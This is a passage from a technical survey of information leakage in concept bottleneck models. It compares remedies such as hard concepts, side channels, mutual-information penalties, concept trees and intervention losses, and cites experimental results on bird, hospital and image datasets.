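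This is good evidence that a model can leak heavily and still rank its named concepts much as a non-leaky model would. The result depends heavily on training, however. Without the penalty, fewer than half of the top five concepts agree, so a user reading those weights would get a rather different picture of which concepts matter.

However, the overlap doesn't measure how much of the decision the named concepts account for. Suppose five concepts have a weight of 1 each and the 500 unnamed numbers have a weight of 0.1 each. If all of them vary independently with a variance of 1, the concepts contribute 5 × 1² = 5 to the variance of the output, and the unnamed numbers contribute 500 × 0.1² = 5. The top five would then be exactly right, but half of the output's variance would come from the unnamed numbers. Their share can be far larger if they tend to rise and fall together.

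The accuracy gap suggests that their share is substantial in the real model. The hybrid model classifies about 26 more birds in every hundred correctly, with nearly the same concept accuracy. After several of its concepts are corrected, it beats the independent model with all concepts corrected, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign that the hybrid model uses leaked information.

Scale could also affect the lists. The concept numbers lie between 0 and 1, but the unnamed ones have no fixed range. If the encoder made them ten times larger and the head made their weights ten times smaller, every prediction would stay the same, but the unnamed numbers would drop down the ranking. Shuffling all 500 together would give a better idea of how much the head depends on them.

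It is also unclear how far the result applies to activation maps. The hybrid model can carry most of the leaked information in separate numbers, and each named concept is still a single number that predicts the concept well. A whitened network's unassigned axes offer a similar side channel, but the maps of its named axes can also hold extra information. A head could use the "black wings" channel to find the beak and still give it the same rank as a non-leaky model would, so comparing rankings wouldn't detect the problem.

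Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that partial explanations are still useful, and that with an incomplete concept set even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions. The first point is fair, and many people would accept a partial explanation to gain 26 points of accuracy. But explaining a model's prediction is different from explaining a bird's species. Although an incomplete concept set can't fully explain which species a bird belongs to, it can fully explain why a model chose a species if the model used only those concepts. The independent model's weights come close to describing its whole calculation from concepts to species, even when its answer is wrong, whereas the hybrid model's concept weights describe only part of its calculation.

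Later work on hybrid models, co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, gives another reason for caution. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained hybrid models with the same kind of penalty on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all the concepts lowered the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the sequences, the loss was at some point higher than before any corrections. The increases were small (the largest in each sequence averaged 0.0054), and the 91.2% includes even tiny ones.

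Verghese and colleagues suggest that the head learns to combine the concepts with the unnamed numbers, so changing one without the other can make its output wrong. Suppose the correct severity grade for an x-ray equals the true label of one concept, either 0 or 1. The encoder sometimes predicts the concept wrongly, and an unnamed number equals the true label minus the prediction. A head that gives the predicted concept and the unnamed number a weight of 1 each is always right, and the concept has the same weight as in the true rule. For an x-ray where the concept is present but the encoder predicts 0, the head computes 0 + 1 = 1. If a doctor corrects the concept to 1, the head computes 1 + 1 = 2, which is the wrong grade.

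## Ways to limit or contain the leakage

The x-ray correction would have worked if the head had received only the predicted concept. Several remedies therefore limit what the head receives. Others train the encoder to drop the extra information, and still others leave it in but try to separate it from the part that a correction changes.

### Giving the head only the score

For a network with activation maps, the most direct remedy is to pool each map into the score that the user reads and pass only that score to the head. The head then cannot use any other information in the map. In Chen and colleagues' ResNet18, which has 512 maps of 7 by 7, this would reduce the head's input from 25,088 numbers to 512, or to seven if the designer also drops the channels without a concept.

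With this remedy, later layers can no longer use the layout of the image. After whitening at layer 2, the rest of the network would have almost no information to use, so it suits only a layer near the end.

This closes the gap between map and score, provided that the head and the user get the same number. It does not prevent leakage through the number itself, which can be considerable, as the experiments with parity and random concepts showed. Under joint training, the task loss still rewards extra information, which only the score can now carry. But every change to the score also affects the concept loss, so that loss at least acts on the extra information.

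### Hard concepts

Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 removes most of the extra information it can carry. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A soft encoder can score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, so the head can distinguish the animals by comparing the two scores. After rounding, both scores are 1 for either animal, and the head can't use them to distinguish cats from dogs.

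The hard model trains the encoder and the head separately on true labels. At test time, it draws 200 sets of hard concepts according to the predicted probabilities, runs the head on each set and averages the predictions. The probabilities affect the result only as weights on these predictions. Since the head never trains on the probabilities, it can't learn to use extra information encoded in them.

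Hard models that draw each concept separately work less well when concepts depend on each other. Suppose a model assigns "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each for a blurred photograph. If it draws them separately, it will give the animal both a quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model draws "fur" first, then predicts "scales" from the image and that result, so it can learn that the two exclude each other.

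They tested this on the birds and on hospital records, where the task is to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Both concept sets are complete. Concept accuracy here means getting every concept right at once:

| Model | Hospital, concepts | Hospital, task | Birds, concepts | Birds, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
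| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never gets all 112 bird attributes right, yet it identifies 82.1% of the birds. The autoregressive model is nearly as accurate without relying on information leaked through its concept predictions. It also responded best to concept corrections on both datasets, while the sequential and joint soft models got worse.

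The bird results overstate the hard models' advantage, though. The soft independent model's encoder trains on concept labels alone, just like the hard model's, so leakage can't explain why the soft model gets 48.1% and the hard one 68.0%. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft models for 60, and gave the hard model a larger head. On the hospital data, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical.

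The 81.4% is also hard to interpret because every bird of a species has the same labels in this dataset, so predicting all 112 correctly is nearly the same as identifying the species. After predicting a few attributes, an autoregressive encoder may have narrowed down the species and could fill in the rest without using the photograph. The list would be accurate but would hardly be a description of the image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* raises the related objection that predicting concepts in sequence makes them harder to disentangle.

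The method is also slower. A training pass on the hospital data took 173 seconds, compared with 27 for the plain hard model. Corrections need extra computation too, because the model must reweight its samples by how well the previously drawn concepts fit the correction.

Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concepts. Lockhart and colleagues try to keep some of it with Monte Carlo dropout. They run the encoder many times with random units switched off, round each result, and give the head the average. On the dataset where an uncertain concept reveals the task label, this raised accuracy from 51.9% with plain rounding to 95.2%. On the four clusters where soft scores leaked the label, accuracy stayed at chance. Averaging the results without rounding them first brought the leak back, and accuracy rose to 83.7%.

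Their average may not always be free of leakage. It is again a real number, and the rounded results should disagree more often for points near the decision surface. The average could therefore carry a coarse version of the distance to that surface, which rounding was meant to remove. The four clusters are probably too far from the surface for this to appear.

When a concept is represented by a map, rounding the map's pooled score leaves the head with one bit for that concept. Hard concepts keep extra information from the head but do not remove it from the encoder. Almudévar and colleagues found as much extra information in the values that autoregressive models compute before rounding as in plain CBMs.

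### A side channel that the user can switch off

If the concept set is incomplete, a hard model has no way to make up for the missing concepts. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes/no values, z, which the model learns for itself. They used 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. Training maximises

log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)]

where E is the average over values of z drawn from the encoder's predictions. The c in the second term is the true label, so the task loss has no path through the predicted concepts. The unassigned number that Mahinpei and colleagues added to their toy model lacked this protection, since joint training could also put extra information into the named numbers beside it.

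The channel also gives a measure of how much the concepts leave out:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

A completeness of 1 means that the image adds no information about the task label beyond what the concepts provide. In the toy task, the label is positive when at least two of x₊, y₊ and z₊ are true. Knowing x₊ and y₊ provides 0.5 of the 1 bit needed to determine that label, so their completeness is 0.5.

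A small extra network can predict z, the channel's unnamed values, from the concepts alone, which amounts to switching the channel off. The model matched the accuracy of a soft joint model trained on the same incomplete concepts when the channel was on, and that of a hard model without the channel when it was off. A user can therefore compare the two predictions to see whether z changed the answer. On the hospital data, correcting concepts worked as well as it did with a complete concept set, but on the bird data it worked less well when training had included only one or two groups of attributes.

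### Penalising the extra information

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training loss that penalises mutual information between bottleneck dimensions, including the unassigned ones, when the concepts are believed to be independent. For maps, a penalty on the full maps can catch a leak that a penalty on the scores would miss. In the two-channel example, the full maps of A and B share 1 bit because both contain c2, but their means share none.

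Mahinpei and colleagues acknowledge that dimensions can share no information and still each mix several concepts. For example, if an image contains four independent facts, one dimension could encode the first two and another the last two. The researchers recommend involving domain experts in defining the concepts and training the model.

Almudévar and colleagues penalise I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ), the information that a representation holds about the image beyond the concept's true label. Under their assumptions this becomes a squared distance, and for yes/no concepts the model minimises

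Ly + β Lc + (γ/2) Σᵢ (gᵢ(x) − tᵢ)²

where gᵢ(x) is the encoder's output for concept i, and the target tᵢ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All images with black wings should thus get the same value. The model also adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each output, which drowns out small deviations. A code that varies around the target with a standard deviation of 0.1 could then convey at most about 0.007 bits.

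They tested the penalty in the same experiments that compared plain CBMs with CEMs. "Extra" is again the percentage of the uncertainty about the omitted task-relevant factors that the representations remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal:

| Model | MPI3D, extra | MPI3D, task | CIFAR-10, extra | CIFAR-10, task | Birds, extra | Birds, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 28.1 | 99.9% | 18.5 | 73.8% | 3.8 | 77.6% |
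| Weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7% | 18.0 | 72.4% | 3.4 | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7 | 46.0% | 18.1 | 70.8% | 2.8 | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9% | 17.6 | 70.5% | 2.4 | 73.5% |

On MPI3D the penalty sharply reduces leakage, as intended, but accuracy collapses too. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider this drop a defect, because the concepts alone cannot solve the task. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removes very little leakage. The encoder gets about 15% of the CIFAR-10 concepts wrong, so it often misses its targets on new images, and its errors can also carry information.

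Concept accuracy barely fell on any dataset. On the bird dataset, it dropped from 96.3% to 95.8% with the strong penalty. Choosing γ is difficult because a designer can't measure leakage about factors nobody has labelled. The oracle impurity score (OIS), which needs only the named concepts, may be a useful guide. Across models, its rank correlation with the extra information ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 on the five datasets.

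*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a different objective. If Z is the hidden layer from which the model computes its concepts Ĉ, training aims to maximise

I(Z; Ĉ) + I(Ĉ; Y) − β I(X; Ĉ)

The last term penalises all information about the image, including the concept itself, so the concept loss has to counteract it. The middle term rewards information about the task, whether or not the true concept labels contain it, so this objective doesn't penalise task leakage as such.

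That may be why accuracy rose. For a soft joint model on the bird dataset, the version that estimates I(X; Ĉ) directly lowered the OIS from 4.7% to 2.0% and raised task accuracy from 70.8% to 72.6%. With the most predictive half of the concepts removed, the OIS fell from 16.3% to 13.2%, still far above the unpenalised model's 4.7% with all its concepts. The OIS of the hard independent model barely changed.

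It is uncertain whether compression causes these gains. In some cases the plain CBMs compressed the image more than the penalised ones. The proposed explanation is that plain models throw away useful information along with the rest. Tests with six values of β showed no clear pattern.

A penalty like Almudévar and colleagues' could remove the information that a concept's map holds beyond its score, if the penalty covered the whole map. Each concept would need one target map for "present" and one for "absent", and training would push all 49 values towards the matching target. Every image with black wings would then have the same map, so the head could learn no more from the map than from a score. This would remove the left-right pattern in channel A, but also any information about where the wings are.

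### Splitting the decision into a tree

In models that take their concepts from CLIP, a large enough set of meaningless concepts can reproduce the image features. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) limits this by replacing the single concept layer with a decision tree. One node might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs. Each node uses its own small set of concepts to compute a probability for each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, times a learned correction factor. For one picture of a cat, an ordinary CBM activated "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the tree uses only in its vehicle branch.

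Their main theoretical claim concerns random concepts. Assume that the image features have d dimensions and that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. Then:

- A single layer of random concepts preserves this separability, with high probability, once their number is on the order of d.
- A tree with m internal nodes needs on the order of d random concepts at every node, or m × d in total.

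The first part agrees with Schmalwasser and colleagues' result for post-hoc CBMs. The second part looks too strong as a general rule, because classes that are far apart can remain separable with many fewer random concepts. Wang and Paschke's own CIFAR-10 results suggest this. The features have 512 dimensions, but a single layer of 64 random dictionary phrases reached 89.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%.

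A tree with four internal nodes reached 76.0% with the same 64 phrases, and 88.9% when each node had its own 64. So the tree makes random concepts less useful, roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, but 76% from meaningless phrases is still a lot of leakage. With meaningful concepts and a budget of 60, the tree reached 91.6% using about seven concepts per class, while two ordinary CBMs reached about 91% using 57.

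The advantage shrinks on larger problems. On ImageNet, with 1,000 concepts, the tree got 72.9% with meaningful concepts and 69.6% with random ones. The method also assumes that the classes form a sensible hierarchy, and it doesn't guarantee that the concepts on a path describe the image. For example, when classifying an image of a weightlifter performing a "clean and jerk", the tree activated the concept "child-sized cleaning tool".

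The tree limits how many concepts the head can combine at once, but it doesn't limit the information in each concept. If every concept came with a 7 by 7 map, a node with 11 concepts would receive 539 numbers, more than the 512 features Wang and Paschke started with.

### Keeping the leakage but containing it

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. If the concepts are incomplete, the image contains information about the task that the concepts lack, I(Y; X | C), and a leak-free model can't use it. He expects concepts to usually be incomplete, because annotation is expensive, nobody can list every useful concept in advance, and models with automatically generated concepts still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. He argues that a practical model has to leak, since people are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy.

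He calls leakage benign if each representation splits into a concept part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, and two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residuals contain everything about the task that the concepts miss.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The concept part adds as much about the task as the true label would, given the rest. (The subscript −i means all concepts except i.)

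Suppose four equally common species differ in whether their wings are black and whether their beak is pointed, and only wing color has a concept. Sufficiency requires the residual to contain the 1 bit about the beak, and localization requires the wings part to supply the other bit. If the residual also held a copy of the wings label, the wings part would add no information, and correcting it might not change the head's prediction.

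The second condition needs care when concepts interact. In the toy task with x₊, y₊ and z₊, a model could separate the concepts cleanly by giving x₊ and y₊ a number each and keeping z₊ in a residual. The left side for x₊ would still be 0.5 bits and the right side 0.31, because knowing z₊ makes x₊ more informative about the answer. The warning sign is a left side that is too *small*, since the concept is then available elsewhere.

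To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss after a full intervention:

L_int = average of Ly(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck after an intervention sets every concept to its true value. He proves that minimising this loss maximises I(Y; R | C), and so favours sufficiency. After the intervention, the head receives C and R, so the lowest loss it can reach is H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C), and training can't change H(Y | C).

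The proof assumes a head flexible enough to reach that minimum. It also assumes that corrections are already localized, so it doesn't show that the loss produces localization. The argument that it does relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Once a correction supplies the true concept, using it should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

There is some evidence that training with concept interventions can align neurons with concepts. In one experiment, a network was trained with no concept loss, but 22 of its neurons were overwritten with true concept labels when computing the intervention loss, L_int. Correcting those neurons then improved the network's predictions, and the neurons came to predict their own concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

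The hybrid bird model discussed earlier was trained with this loss as its extra penalty, and it reached 73.3% accuracy against 47.6% for an independent CBM, with almost equal concept AUCs. Without the loss, large hybrid models barely responded to corrections when the concept set was incomplete. The loss adds only about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

It works best when corrections don't change the residual. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, joint models with one number per concept started out more accurate than the independent model, then lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information. L_int covers only the case where every concept is correct, so it gives no direct protection when a user corrects only a few. This may be why Verghese and colleagues found so many harmful partial corrections.

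Havasi and colleagues and Almudévar and colleagues both argue, in some form, that leakage prevents users from reconstructing the decision from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete set of concepts causes this problem in any model. That isn't true of his independent model, because a user could recompute its answer from its 22 concept scores and its weights. His stronger point is that the leak-free model may be too inaccurate to be worth explaining.

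He also concedes that leakage can help a model learn shortcuts, such as relying on a background that happens to correlate with a species, and that corrections may stop working when the data change. He considers shortcuts a general problem of neural networks and does not address them.

### What localization would require of a map

Unlike the hybrid model, an activation map has no obvious place for the residual. If the score is the mean, a designer could treat the mean as the concept part and the deviations from it, which sum to zero, as the residual. Correcting c1 in channel A from 0 to 1 would then add 1 to every value and preserve the left-right pattern that carries c2. If the score is the maximum, there is no such fixed split, because lowering the maximum means changing whichever values are too high.

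But in a real detector, the pattern usually reveals the concept too. The earlier 4 by 4 map had one strong response in a corner and a mean of exactly 0, so the entire response would count as residual. A user could set the mean to "absent" and the peak would still reach the head. To keep the pattern from giving the head a second copy of the concept, maps of birds without black wings would need peaks just as convincing as those of birds with them, which would make the maps useless for showing where the wings are.

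A simpler approach would be to give the head the pooled score and send the layout through a separate channel that is explicitly left unlabeled, as in Havasi and colleagues' model. That channel might still contain a copy of the concept, but a researcher could shuffle it or switch it off without changing the score.
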